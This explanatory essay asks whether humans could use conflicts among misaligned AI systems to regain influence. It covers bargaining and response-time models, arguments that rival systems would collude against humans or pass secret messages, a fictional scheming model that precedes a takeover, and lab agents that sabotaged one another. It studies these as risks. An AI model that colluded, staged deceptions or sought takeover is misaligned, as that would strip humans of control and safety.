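# Human decision speed and the pace of rivalry among AI systems

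## Openings between rival AI systems and the time needed to use them

Writers on AI risk call a world multipolar when several AI systems, or groups of systems, hold power and none dominates. In a unipolar world, one system has prevailed over all the others. The difference matters most when the systems are misaligned, meaning their goals conflict with what their makers or humanity want, and humans can no longer simply switch them off. In a multipolar world of this kind, humans might still run power stations, own land, staff chip factories and command armed forces. But they would not be the strongest party, and much of what happened to them would depend on how the AI systems dealt with one another.

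AI systems at odds with humanity would probably be at odds with one another too, and some people hope this could make humans safer. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes the idea that humans could set up situations in which each system gains by turning on the others and cooperating with people, though the paper argues, as its title indicates, that the systems would ally against humans. A more modest hope is that fierce competition at an early stage might keep all the systems too occupied to plan for control of the wider world for a while, which would give humans longer to react.

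The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a more careful case for this hope in a draft on how many superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than any human) to expect. If one in ten such systems shared human values, a single winner would have a one-in-ten chance of being a friendly ruler. If many systems survived, about a tenth of them would be on humanity's side. Even if most were hostile, humans might keep some influence inside a coalition, as small states do. They tentatively favour this multipolar outcome, in which many systems survive, but caution that long and fruitless warfare among the systems could make humanity a civilian casualty.

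The same draft gives a reason to doubt that the rivals would coexist for long. The first capable system would have a motive to disable later ones before they could protect themselves. In the draft's model, the first system succeeds whenever its attack takes less time than the rival's lag plus the time the rival needs to build a defence. With an average attack time of 6, a lag of 60 and a defence time of 3, in any unit of time, a single winner is nearly certain. With an attack time of 30 and a lag of 15, the chance of a single winner drops to about 0.3 per cent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally think it fairly likely that attacks would be quicker than defences, and quicker than the lag between one system and the next. Either condition would be enough to produce a single winner, so a balance among rivals may not last.

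### Broken alliances, open conflicts and weakened leaders

If rival AI systems coexisted, their relations would presumably change from time to time. An opening is a change that humans could use to gain influence or safety. Openings could take at least three forms, which would look different from outside and end in different ways.

When an alliance between AI systems breaks, humans can gain an opening to bargain. Suppose systems A and B have agreed never to bargain with humans separately, but A discovers that B has been copying its research and ends the agreement. A loses the electricity that B supplied, and a human-run utility has some to spare. The utility's government could ask for something in return, such as inspectors inside A's data centres. The opening lasts until A and B reconcile or A builds its own generators. Humans might easily miss it, since a private agreement can lapse without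 any public event.

An open conflict would usually be easier to see. Suppose C and D start wrecking each other's data centres. C runs a region's water network and has locked the human engineers out, but it now needs every processor for its own defence. The engineers could retake the network while C has none to spare to stop them. Their chance ends when one side wins or both agree to stop, and the fighting may destroy the pumps before then.

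A leading system can also weaken without any quarrel. Suppose E, the strongest system, loses a third of its computing power when a faulty update spreads through its machines. Smaller systems that had deferred to E begin to withhold cooperation, and humans could join them in a coalition on terms that E would have blocked a week earlier. Once E has restored its machines from backup, the coalition is much less useful, and its members may regret having revealed their willingness to oppose E.

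### The response-time test

The window is the time between the start of an opening and the moment when acting on it no longer works. Response time is the time humans need to notice the opening, decide what to do and carry it out, added together. The test adopted here sets one against the other. An opening is usable only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < window.

The idea that these openings last a limited time is a framing devised for this question, not an established law. An opening begins when relations between the systems change, not when humans find out, so it can close before a slow intelligence service has told any minister about it. It can also close while the systems are still in conflict, for instance because the system that needed human help has found that help elsewhere.

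Suppose the broken alliance between A and B leaves a window of 30 days. Humans need four days to notice the break, five to agree on an offer and one to deliver it, a total of 10 days, which leaves 20 to spare. Now suppose the two systems quarrel and reconcile fifty times faster. The window shrinks to 14.4 hours, but the humans still need 240 hours, so they would have to move about 17 times faster to be in time. Even a government that could decide instantly would miss the window, because noticing the break takes 96 hours.

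The figure of fifty is only an illustration. In this example, humans would be too late if the rivalry ran more than three times as fast. A window that depended on building a factory or moving a weapon, however, would not shrink in proportion to how fast the rivals think. Averages can also mislead. If half of all windows lasted 5 days and the other half 55, the average would still be 30 days, but a 10-day response would miss all the 5-day windows, and humans would not know in advance which kind they faced.

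Computer security uses a similar test. Winn Schwartau, a security author, proposed that a protective device is good enough if it holds out for longer than the defender needs to detect an attack and respond. In his example, detection and response at a jewellery shop together take 121 seconds. A display window that breaks at the first blow fails the test because it leaves robbers two minutes to work, while toughened glass that held for three minutes would pass. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) models the rule as a game between an attacker and a defender. The main change needed for AI rivalry is to treat deciding as a separate step, because a response may require a vote, which a shop alarm does not.

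Farhang and Grossklags open with a hijacking that was detected almost immediately but still met with a failed response. Early on 17 February 2014, the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight to Rome told ground control that he had hijacked the plane and was heading for Geneva, where he landed at 6:02 a.m. The Swiss Air Force sent no escort because it did not operate before 8 a.m. on weekdays, during lunch, or at weekends.

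More often, the delay is in noticing. In the 150 hacking and malware incidents for which Farhang and Grossklags found an exact discovery time, victims took 198 days on average to discover the breach, and only about a third found it within 60 days. In all four records that also gave an exact time for the data theft, the thieves had finished before the victim noticed. These samples are small and come from an incomplete public database. The attackers were also hiding, though rival AI systems might well hide their conflicts too.

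### Leverage, collusion and staged splits

A fast response achieves nothing if humans have nothing to respond with. They must hold something that a rival wants or fears, where "wants" and "fears" are shorthand for what a system reliably acts to get or to avoid. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, works out how much that is worth in a bargaining model. Take an AI that does not care about humans at all. Write θ for the fraction of its full output that it could achieve without them, and γ for the damage they could do to it if talks failed, as a fraction of that same output. The AI will agree to leave humans as well off as they were before AI only if

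(1 − θ) + γ > the share of resources humans need for that.

Suppose the AI could produce 90 per cent of its output without human help, and humans could destroy another 5 per cent. Humans then have leverage of 15 per cent, made up of the 10 per cent that depends on their help and the 5 per cent they could destroy. If they need a fifth of all resources, they will not get it.

In this model, when several AI systems bid for human cooperation, they push its price up to 1 − θ, which is 10 per cent in the example, but no higher. As θ approaches 1, the price falls to zero however many bidders there are. In Mohseni's terms, competition sets the price of what humans supply but creates no demand for it. Humans also lose the benefit if they compete among themselves. Where several identical groups can each supply the same input, the AI can play them off against one another, and each group ends up with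 no more than it would have had without a deal.

This may not apply strictly to openings, for two reasons. First, the threshold is for an arrangement that keeps humans as well off as before, and a rival could give up far less by making a single useful concession. Second, the model lets a losing bidder keep whatever it can produce alone. In a real conflict the loser might be destroyed, so a system close to defeat could have reason to offer a lot for a small amount of help. The model leaves out this kind of demand, which might last only while the outcome was in doubt.

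In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) is more hopeful about competition. In one version of the model, each superintelligence controls its own area, humans can move part of their production to a rival's area, and the local system must choose between taking everything and taking only some. Suppose that taking everything yields 10 units this year and 2 in every later year, because people have left, while taking some yields 6 every year. Restraint is worthwhile for the system if it values a unit next year at least half as much as a unit now. But Thompson assumes that humans see each theft and respond within the same round, and whether they can act that fast is in doubt. Humans also lose the option of moving their production if the systems collude.

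Sceptics expect rival AI systems to collude against humans. The If Anyone Builds It page *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* compares the plan to a few children nominally in charge of a city of sociopaths. The sociopaths start out in warring factions, and the children may profit for a while, but not for long once the sociopaths can take the children's treasure for themselves. An older post on Kaj Sotala's website, *AI risk model* (2016), calls the benefit of playing AI systems against each other "highly unobvious". Neither page shows that collusion must happen, but given their arguments, it is risky to assume that different goals will keep the systems from colluding once humans have something worth dividing.

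Humans would also have to tell a real split from a staged one, which has been hard even with human rivals. *The CIA and Double Demonology* (Ford 1998) recounts how American officials came to accept that the Soviet Union and Communist China had fallen out. CIA analysts pointed to differences between Soviet and Chinese propaganda as early as April 1952, but they had little hard evidence until about 1960, and many policymakers continued to believe in a united bloc. Ford reports that in December 1959 a senior CIA officer was still assuring the National Security Council that the strains were "genuine and not a fabrication".

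The Soviet defector Golitsyn held out longer, maintaining that the Soviet-Chinese split was a deception meant to lull the West, according to Crime Library's *James Jesus Angleton*. He saw aerial photographs of a huge military build-up along the Soviet-Chinese border only as proof of how far Soviet intelligence would go to keep up the deception. Angleton, who ran counterintelligence at the CIA, sided with him.

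AI systems might find such a deception easier to stage. If Anyone Builds It points out that separately trained models can already pass each other secret messages, so visible hostility would not rule out a private agreement. A quarrel in which both sides lost something hard to replace, such as a chip plant, would be more convincing. But waiting for such proof takes time, and the response-time test counts that time as part of noticing.

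### Why the evidence is indirect

No one has observed powerful AI systems outside human control competing with one another, so there is no record of how long openings between them last. There is also little formal theory. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a single AI facing a single human authority and describes attempts to play several systems off against each other as "difficult to formalize".

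The closest thing to an observed rivalry between AI systems comes from laboratory experiments. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments in which groups of the company's Claude agents failed to coordinate, colluded and sabotaged one another. In one experiment, described in Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026), researchers gave several agents the same computer system and told each to rewrite the same program in a different language, without mentioning the others. The agents were fighting within four hours of noticing one another. Because people set the tasks and controlled the machine, this is evidence of how quickly a conflict can start, but not of what humans could gain from one.

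The rest of the evidence comes from neighbouring subjects. Evidence on the length of the window includes theoretical arguments about whether AI systems would outpace humans, measurements of AI speed and of the physical steps that limit it, and histories of splits between rival states. It also includes automated markets, weapons and cyberattacks, where machines already act on each other faster than people can follow. Evidence on response time includes records of how quickly governments and international bodies have acted, nuclear false alarms that left officials minutes to decide, experiments on people who decide with AI advice, and cases in which officials approved an action in advance. Each kind of evidence lacks some part of the scenario. For example, both sides in the diplomatic histories moved at the pace of human diplomats, and trading programs do not form alliances or bargain over power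 stations.

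## Theoretical arguments about whether humans could keep up

Four arguments suggest that humans would act too slowly to use an opportunity created by rivalry among AI systems. First, the rivals might outbid any human offer before humans resumed negotiating. Second, they might strike bargains that humans understood too poorly to join. Third, human decisions might fall behind because people and their institutions had not sped up with everything else. Fourth, the systems might find ways to manage without humans because humans took so long to answer.

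### Rivals that meet more often than humans can

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, starts from a familiar pattern: powerful groups that hate each other still manage to exploit a weaker group together. Oligarchs do it to their own country, and colonisers from enemy nations have done it to native peoples. Ruthenis explains this without supposing any loyalty among the powerful:

1. Powerful parties talk to one another more often, and with less effort, than either of them talks to the weaker party.
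2. Each meeting is a chance to defend one's interests and to answer offers made elsewhere.
3. The weaker party misses most of the meetings.
4. So the terms drift towards what suits the powerful parties, even if they are enemies.

Ruthenis illustrates this with an invented pre-industrial tribe whose land two industrial nations want to colonise. The nations are old adversaries and have no particular quarrel with the tribe. A tribesman who knows the territory sees a chance to decide which nation wins, and asks to meet both sides. He leaks to each some of what the other has told him, then picks a partner. He offers the tribe's help in trapping the other nation if the partner shares its protection and prosperity. The partner considers this seriously, because the tribe asks for little and the partner would like to harm its enemy. But both nations have already noticed the scheming, and each knows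 that the other has noticed.

The partner meets its enemy several times before it next sees the tribesman. They haggle over the territory and perhaps over a treaty or trade deal. In one meeting, the partner gains an advantage by hinting that the tribe dislikes the enemy. The enemy grows a little more suspicious of a trap, which makes the tribesman's offer worth a little less. After a few more hints, both nations understand the plan. The partner would still gain slightly by buying the tribe's exclusive help in finding resources, but the enemy can now make a counter-offer that the tribe couldn't match, so the two nations join forces against the tribe.

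The story shows how an offer could lose its value, but only real colonial history could show how often this happens. It also shows that how often the parties meet matters more than how fast they think. If the tribesman sees his partner once a month and the two nations meet daily, the nations have about thirty chances to undercut him before he can improve his terms. A slower thinker who was always present might do better than a genius who attended once a month. Human envoys in constant contact with an AI system would therefore reduce the human disadvantage, provided that they had authority to change an offer on the spot.

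The outcome also depends on two details of the story. The enemy can outbid the tribe because the two nations have other business to trade, whereas two AI systems trying to destroy each other might have much less to offer one another. The tribesman's proposal is also slow, which lets his partner use it as a bargaining chip between meetings. If he had sold a map and taken payment at the first meeting, the enemy would have had no time to respond. The argument is therefore strong against elaborate alliances but weaker against quick exchanges.

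### Bargains that humans cannot join

*AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) gives a different reason why humans would be left out of coordination among AI systems. The essay is a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster from AI more capable than people. Its 34th point is that superintelligences could coordinate by reasoning about one another's code, but humans could not take part because they cannot reason reliably about such code. Twenty superintelligences with different goals would therefore naturally end up cooperating with one another and not with humanity. The 35th point adds that playing such systems off against each other stops working once they can coordinate in this way.

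Ruthenis describes how such a bargain might work. Each system writes down its own goals precisely. Together they design a successor whose goals are a weighted sum of theirs, and agree to hand it all their resources once humans are out of the way. Each can check that the successor will keep the bargain. Humans could not check this or write down their own values precisely, so they could not join even if invited. In the most extreme version, the systems exchange no messages. Each works out what the others would accept, much as two criminals who know each other well can guess which alibi the other will give.

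If this is right, faster human institutions would not help much. A government that answered within a second would still be unable to check the contract, and its intelligence services would have nothing to intercept if the systems reconciled without messages. But the argument requires systems that can predict one another extremely well. In an online exchange with the engineer Eric Drexler, Yudkowsky accepted that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate, but asked what humans could do with them to protect the world from stronger systems six months later. Six months is long compared with the examples so far, though the figure was illustrative and not an estimate. *AGI Ruin* similarly does not claim that alignment would be impossible with a century and unlimited retries.

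Drexler thought that ruling out a promising approach required something close to a theorem, and that general remarks about what smart entities would do fell well short of that. His answer about the six months was that systems too limited to collude could still excel at bounded tasks such as engineering design, planning and mock attacks, and that humans could use that work to build physical defences before stronger systems arrived. Another participant doubted that anyone would find such systems before less careful researchers had built more general ones.

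Participants in the same exchange also discussed whether rivals with different goals gain by colluding. Suppose two systems can either remove humans and toss a coin for control of the world, or quarrel and let humans shut both of them down. If each scores 1 for winning control and 0 for anything else, the coin toss is worth 0.5 to each and the shutdown is worth 0, so they collude. If each instead scores −1 when its rival wins, the toss is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, the same as being shut down, so they gain nothing by colluding. This result depends on the two goals being exact opposites, and ordinary differences would not be enough. One participant raised the possibility that a system might side with humans against its rival, an option the example leaves out.

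That possibility came up again in an online discussion linked to Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin's response to AI 2027, a forecast told as a story. One participant asked why AI factions would collude with each other rather than with some group of humans, since a single faction could expose all the rest. Humans might even be more credible partners, because they can bind themselves through legal institutions that they intend to keep, whereas a system plotting to break the law can offer its fellow plotters little more than its word. The participant compared this with revolutions, after which the winners often turn on one another.

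Whether an AI system gains more by telling humans about a plot than by staying silent depends on how likely it thinks the plot is to succeed and how likely it thinks humans are to keep their promise of a reward. Suppose twenty systems plan to divide the world equally, 5 per cent each, and one of them gives the plot a 40 per cent chance of success. Its expected share is then 2 per cent. If humans offer 6 per cent for information, and the system thinks there is a 50 per cent chance they will keep their promise, it can expect 3 per cent from informing, which is the better choice. If it gives the plot a 90 per cent chance, its expected share rises to 4.5 per cent and staying silent is better. The figures are invented, and the example leaves out revenge by the other nineteen systems. It also leaves out the possibility that a system gains little from extra resources beyond some point, in which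 case a small but reliable reward might be enough.

The other side objected that humans were unlikely to make credible offers of large shares, even if doing so would save them. The plotters also might not have to trust each other's promises, because they could arrange for all of them to keep some bargaining power after a takeover, and humans might be unable to tell which faction was lying. The first participant replied that some evidence would be easy to understand, such as a system's attempt to copy itself out of its developer's computers. An informer needs to send only one message, which avoids the problem of frequent meetings, but officials might then spend weeks deciding whether to believe it.

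### A world that speeds up around its decision-makers

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosophers MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) write about fast technological change in general, not rivalry among AI systems. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century's worth of technology in less than a decade. To illustrate this, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening within ten years. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test the first atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

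MacAskill and Moorhouse point out a flaw in this version. If every process ran ten times faster, Kennedy would also think and talk ten times faster, and history would follow the same course. The time available to respond and the time needed to respond would both shrink to a tenth, so a response that was quick enough before would still be.

In their second version, technology changes as much and as fast as it did in the real century, but every human is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, about a tenth of a normal waking day. A 13-day missile crisis would then leave the president's advisers a little under 22 waking hours to understand the crisis, argue and decide. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

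The second version fits rivalry among AI systems better because it slows only one side. The rivals would determine the length of the window, while humans would account for most of the response time. Unlike a simple deadline, this version also shows how a government might respond in time but badly, because it had used its few waking hours to find out what was going on and had none left to compare options.

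The argument behind both versions has three premises. AI greatly speeds up some kinds of work; human thought, conversation and institutional schedules do not speed up to match; and important decisions about the results still need humans. If all three hold, humans have less time to think about each decision. The second premise is probably the safest, though officials can work through the night and postpone other business. In support of the first, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort could grow about 25-fold a year. They assume that each year models become ten times more efficient to run and the computing power for running them grows 2.5-fold. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year.

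That estimate measures the amount of work, not directly its speed. Twenty-five times as many AI researchers can explore 25 times as many ideas at once, but that does not shorten a conversation between two rival systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that developers could instead use extra computing power to give each AI researcher longer chains of reasoning, which might improve the bargaining without adding meetings. The compressed century therefore makes it plausible that humans would face more openings and more dangers each year, but it is weaker evidence that each opening would close sooner.

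Everything else would speed up unevenly. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect smaller gains where progress needs slow or expensive experiments, as in drug development. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that even a superintelligence would have to wait for its experiments and that major breakthroughs would still take months or years. It adds that compulsory approvals would slow such a system more than they slow people. Human researchers spend much of their time on unproductive searching, which they can do while waiting for permission, whereas a more efficient system would have less to do in the meantime.

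Such delays help humans only with some kinds of opportunity. If a system must develop a new type of generator before it can do without a human electricity supplier, testing might give humans a year to act. Two systems could reconcile quickly, because that requires no experiments. Approval requirements also cause delays only if someone can enforce them. Systems outside human control would presumably ignore a permit office, though they might have to wait for people who still ran a port or a chip factory.

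### The slow chief executive

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology, illustrates the difference in pace with an imagined company in *Control Inversion* (2025). The company is growing rapidly and runs 50 times as fast as its human chief executive. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the company gets through 400 hours, or ten 40-hour working weeks. If the executive takes a day to answer a question, the staff wait 50 of their days.

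Clark (2025), summarizing Aguirre's analogy in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 435*, describes a company whose staff mean well but work faster than their executive. Waiting for the executive holds the company back, so the staff develop ways around the executive and make more and more decisions themselves. The executive can lose control without anyone rebelling, because the delays are reason enough to shift decisions elsewhere. Aguirre concludes that differences in speed, narrow channels of communication and diverging goals would together leave humans with only weak control over superintelligence.

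The figure of one fiftieth is an assumption, and Aguirre uses other figures elsewhere. A website based on his essay *Keep the Future Human* describes an imagined system that operates ten times faster than the reader, while the essay, published in March 2025, says that superintelligent systems could operate hundreds of times faster. Waiting puts the company at some disadvantage at any ratio above one, so the choice of figure doesn't change the direction of the argument, but it can greatly affect whether humans miss a particular window.

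A speed ratio is the number of times faster an AI system completes a given kind of work than the humans it is compared with. If the whole quarrel speeds up by that ratio, humans are too late when

speed ratio > window at human pace ÷ response time.

If a quarrel between human governments would last two years, and a human response takes 10 days, humans can respond before the quarrel ends only if AI systems conduct it at no more than 730 ÷ 10 = 73 times human speed. At ten times human speed, the quarrel lasts 73 days and humans have plenty of time. At fifty times, it lasts 14.6 days and they are just quick enough. At two hundred times, it lasts less than four days and they are too late. Each of these speeds fits at least one of Aguirre's descriptions, so the analogy cannot show whether humans could keep up without measurements of how quickly AI systems do the relevant work.

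The analogy also needs adjusting for a world of rivals, because the executive is formally in charge of one organisation, whereas humans facing several AI systems would be outsiders with something to sell. The systems would still be under pressure to avoid delays. A system that needs electricity from a human utility and waits ten days for approval of every new contract has a reason to build its own generators, even if the electricity is cheap. That would lower the price of human help, as in Mohseni's model. Slow answers could therefore do lasting damage, because humans would miss the current opportunity and have less to offer at the next one.

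However, Aguirre sets a high standard for meaningful control. He requires that humans be able to understand the system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, overrule its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. A group trying to exploit a conflict between AI systems might need only one concession, such as the return of a water network. Similarly, an executive too slow to run a company could still sell it a building. Even if Aguirre is right that humans could not control a superintelligence, they might still gain something from a conflict between two such systems.

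### Offers that are ready before the opening

Aguirre's website also replaces the executive with a potted fern. A loyal AI tries to carry out the wishes of the fern that created it. It has some detailed notes and can ask only one question a week. Aguirre doubts that the fern is in control, since the AI must make so many judgements for itself. However, the AI can read the notes at any time, while it has to wait to ask its weekly question.

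Humans can use that advantage by making a standing offer. They publish in advance what they will give for a specified act, and any system can accept at a time that suits it. The idea draws on a literature about deals with misaligned AI systems that their developers still control. Lukas Finnveden's *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AI* (2025) considers whether such cooperation could lower the risk of a takeover. In return, humans might promise to help an AI later with any harmless goals it has.

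*Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny et al., 2025) gives a fictional example in which a misaligned model called CoCo-Q never tries to take over, because no opportunity looks promising enough to justify the risk of getting caught. Its developers never learn that it is misaligned and get too little safety research out of it. In December 2028 they deploy CoCo-R, a more capable misaligned model, and this eventually leads to an AI takeover. Stastny and colleagues think a deal with CoCo-Q could have prevented the deployment, but the developers would have had to offer it before anyone knew there was an emergency.

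A standing offer can greatly shorten response time. In the earlier example of a broken alliance, humans spent nine of their ten days noticing the break and agreeing on an offer. With a standing offer, they have already agreed on the terms, and the AI system makes itself known by accepting, so only the one day for delivery remains. But in the version that ran fifty times faster, the window was 14.4 hours, so a day is still too long. Humans would have to automate the delivery as well, or persuade the system to do its part now and wait for payment.

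An AI system that agrees to be paid later has to trust humans, and such trust is scarce. In *Being honest with AIs*, Finnveden observes that AI systems are badly placed to judge human promises because humans have so much control over those systems. *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*, from the research organisation Forethought, adds that humans routinely lie to AI systems during tests, so a system might mistake a real offer for another test. Forethought wants AI companies to adopt policies early that state when they intend to be honest. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends deals that both sides can complete and verify soon, without relying on long-term promises. Such deals would also suit a short window.

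An AI system might also be unable to give convincing evidence that it is misaligned, which would make its confession much less valuable, as a comment on *Making deals with early schemers* points out. Whether it has feelings about the deal matters less. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer in *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that an AI only has to act as if it can make deals.

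It is unclear how much of this applies to rival systems outside human control. According to a co-author's summary of *Making deals with early schemers*, AI systems powerful enough to take over would probably refuse deals, while weaker ones might accept for lack of a better option. A system losing to a rival could be in the weaker position even if it were far more capable than any human. It might also find human offers easier to believe than a model in a test does, because it could check for itself whether humans had paid others. But humans would have less power to make it keep its side of a deal.

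Standing offers are also vulnerable to the kind of bargaining that ruined the tribesman's plan. All the rivals can read the terms, so a system trying to keep its partner loyal can see exactly how much it must give, and the partner can use the human offer to get more from that system without accepting it. Humans could raise their offer automatically within preset limits, but a rival might discover those limits too. The offer is most likely to work when the rival has nothing better to give, or when a system can accept and finish the exchange before anyone can make a better offer.

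### Stalemates that speed does not end

Some opportunities for humans to intervene might last a long time no matter how fast the AI systems think. Two systems might quickly discover that neither can defeat the other and that no division of resources satisfies both. If the obstacle is a balance of strength, more bargaining would not help them, just as a drawn chess position stays drawn however quickly two programs reach it. Humans could then have months to approach each side.

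*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* claims that powerful agents with conflicting goals usually settle into a stable arrangement in which they benefit each other, avoid conflict, or ignore one another. This gives some support to the idea of a lasting balance, but not all of these arrangements would be good for humans. Two AI systems that benefited each other might have formed the alliance that Ruthenis expects. Conflict avoidance looks more useful to humans, since each system would still fear the other and might offer humans something in return for their help.

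A stalemate between AI systems would also be harder to maintain if their capabilities kept growing. A division that matched their strengths in March might look unfair by June, so neither could be sure that the other would honour it. That could keep them from reconciling, which would prolong the opening for humans to act, but it could also tempt the side that was falling behind to attack while it still had a chance. If the balance depended on software, a new program could upset it overnight, but if it depended on chip factories and power stations, it would shift only as fast as one side could build or destroy them.

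## Measured AI speed and the physical limits on rivalry

Whether humans could keep up with a rivalry between AI systems depends on how much faster the systems work, which varies by task. AI systems already write text tens or hundreds of times faster than people type. In 2026, they also finished some large software projects several times faster than the engineers in charge estimated a human team could, and in one case about 33 times faster. Power lines, chip plants and cargo ships have not sped up in the same way, so opportunities that depend on them should last longer.

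### How fast AI systems think

The processors that run most AI models tick about a billion times a second, while the connections between brain cells typically fire between 1 and 100 times. It is tempting to conclude that AI thinks at least ten million times faster than people. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Ege Erdil explains why this is wrong. A single tick achieves almost nothing. On one widely used AI chip, it takes about 30 ticks just to reach the nearest store of memory. The useful step is a matrix multiplication, in which the chip combines a large table of the model's numbers with the text so far. Erdil estimates writing speed from that step:

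1. A matrix multiplication that makes good use of the chip takes about 100 microseconds.
2. A typical language model has about 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that must happen in order, which makes 200.
3. One pass through the model therefore takes 200 × 100 microseconds, or 20 milliseconds, and produces one token, which is a word or part of a word.
4. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the model can write about 50 tokens a second.

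The chip can work on many conversations during the same 20 milliseconds, which raises its total output but doesn't make any single conversation finish sooner. A commenter on the essay converts 50 tokens a second to roughly 20 words a second, about 20 times the speed of a fast typist, who writes about one word a second.

Erdil's figure describes the chips and models of the time, and the essayist Gwern argues in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* that models are still far from the physical limits on speed. Gwern starts from a specialised machine that wrote 1,500 tokens a second and finished a programming task in 1.5 seconds. Engineers could go further by designing programming languages that need fewer tokens, cutting wasteful reasoning, removing layers, or wiring a finished model directly into a chip. Gwern would not be surprised if these changes together cut the task to 10 milliseconds, which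 is 150 times faster. This is a guess, and the gains may not fully combine, since a model with fewer layers usually gives worse answers.

Gwern also doubts that anyone would need complicated programs within milliseconds. But rivals might, because a small advantage in speed can decide a contest. A robot hand that reacts fast enough to the shape its opponent is forming can win every round of rock-paper-scissors without any strategy. Two AI systems in conflict could therefore have reason to pay for speed that ordinary customers would not.

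Ordinary customers already get more than 50 tokens a second. MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026) lists June 2026 speeds of 222 tokens a second for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, 358 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and 1,075 for Mercury 2, which drafts many tokens at once instead of strictly one after another. Larger models tend to be slower. The version of DeepSeek's flagship released in August 2026 wrote about 78 tokens a second. At the same conversion rate, these speeds range from about 31 words a second for DeepSeek to 430 for Mercury 2.

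Memory speed is one reason large models remain slower. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of a model with a trillion weights (the numbers a model learns in training) running on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. The rack must read about 500 gigabytes of weights to write each token, which would take about 0.9 milliseconds at the rated memory speed. But real systems reach only about 30 per cent of that speed and lose a further 5 milliseconds per token to other delays, so each token takes about 8 milliseconds, which is roughly 127 tokens a second. Operators can roughly triple that rate by having a small model predict several tokens ahead while the large one checks them in a single pass.

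A model that produces more tokens per second can still take longer to finish a task, because many models write long private reasoning before they answer. In late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* listed GPT-6 Luna as the quickest, at 0.6 minutes per task on its lowest reasoning setting. Neither of the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, was among the four quickest. Tasks that involve operating ordinary computer programs take much longer. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes per task on a test of such work, down from about 75 for an earlier model.

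None of these tests involves bargaining, but they allow a rough estimate of how long it would take. Suppose two systems settle a dispute in 100 messages of 500 words each. At DeepSeek's speed, writing them takes about 27 minutes. If each system also produces ten words of private reasoning for every word it sends, the total rises to nearly five hours. Human delegations that exchanged one message a day would need 100 days, so the systems would be almost 500 times faster. Most of that gain comes from removing the waits between messages. The systems might also have to wait, for instance while one inspected the other's data centres.

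### Speed on whole projects

The time taken to finish a whole project is a better guide to AI speed than writing speed, because it includes time spent on mistakes, checks and dead ends. The best-documented case is Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code. Its creator used an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. One engineer with up to 64 AI agents working at once needed 11 days, a speed ratio of about 33.

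The agents spent only a small part of those 11 days writing. At their peak rate of about 1,300 lines a minute, they could have written the million or so lines of the final change in 13 hours. The project took about twenty times as long because none of the first draft worked. The agents had to fix about 16,000 errors before the program would compile, and then get it to pass the existing tests on six kinds of computer. About two minutes into the main run, some agents also began setting aside or discarding changes that others had made, and Sumner had to change their instructions.

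The ratio also depends on which date is taken as the end of the work. After the 11 days, the team carried out 11 rounds of security review and fixed 19 faults that the translation had introduced. Anthropic's coding tool first used the new Bun in a version released on 17 June, 45 days after the work began. Counting to that date gives a ratio of about 8, though a human rewrite would also have needed checks after completion.

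GitHub's rewrite of the software behind its Copilot coding agent went more slowly. It produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks, for roughly $120,000 in AI use, according to Jovanović (2026) in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*. Toub (2026), the engineer who led the work, describes a rewrite of this size as unaffordable before AI agents in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*. Toub has estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two, which is about 3.6 to 7.2 times as long.

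Part of the gap may come from how the two projects used people. Bun's agents replaced everything at once. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that GitHub divided the change into 128 parts with human review and kept releasing new versions throughout. Even so, no human read all the new code. Rival systems outside human control would not have to wait for human reviewers or keep customers supplied with updates, so Bun's ratio may be closer to theirs.

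Anthropic reported in November 2026 that dozens of agents working under one researcher had written the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. No human team had finished the same job, so the ratio of AI speed to human speed can't be calculated.

All three projects had a quick and reliable test of success. Bun's agents could run more than a million automatic checks, and a proof checker accepts or rejects each step. Work without such a test may go more slowly. At OpenAI, three engineers directing AI agents built a new product from an empty folder and took five months to reach about a million lines of code. That is around fourteen times as long as Bun took for a similar amount. OpenAI's team used older models, but it also had to decide what to build.

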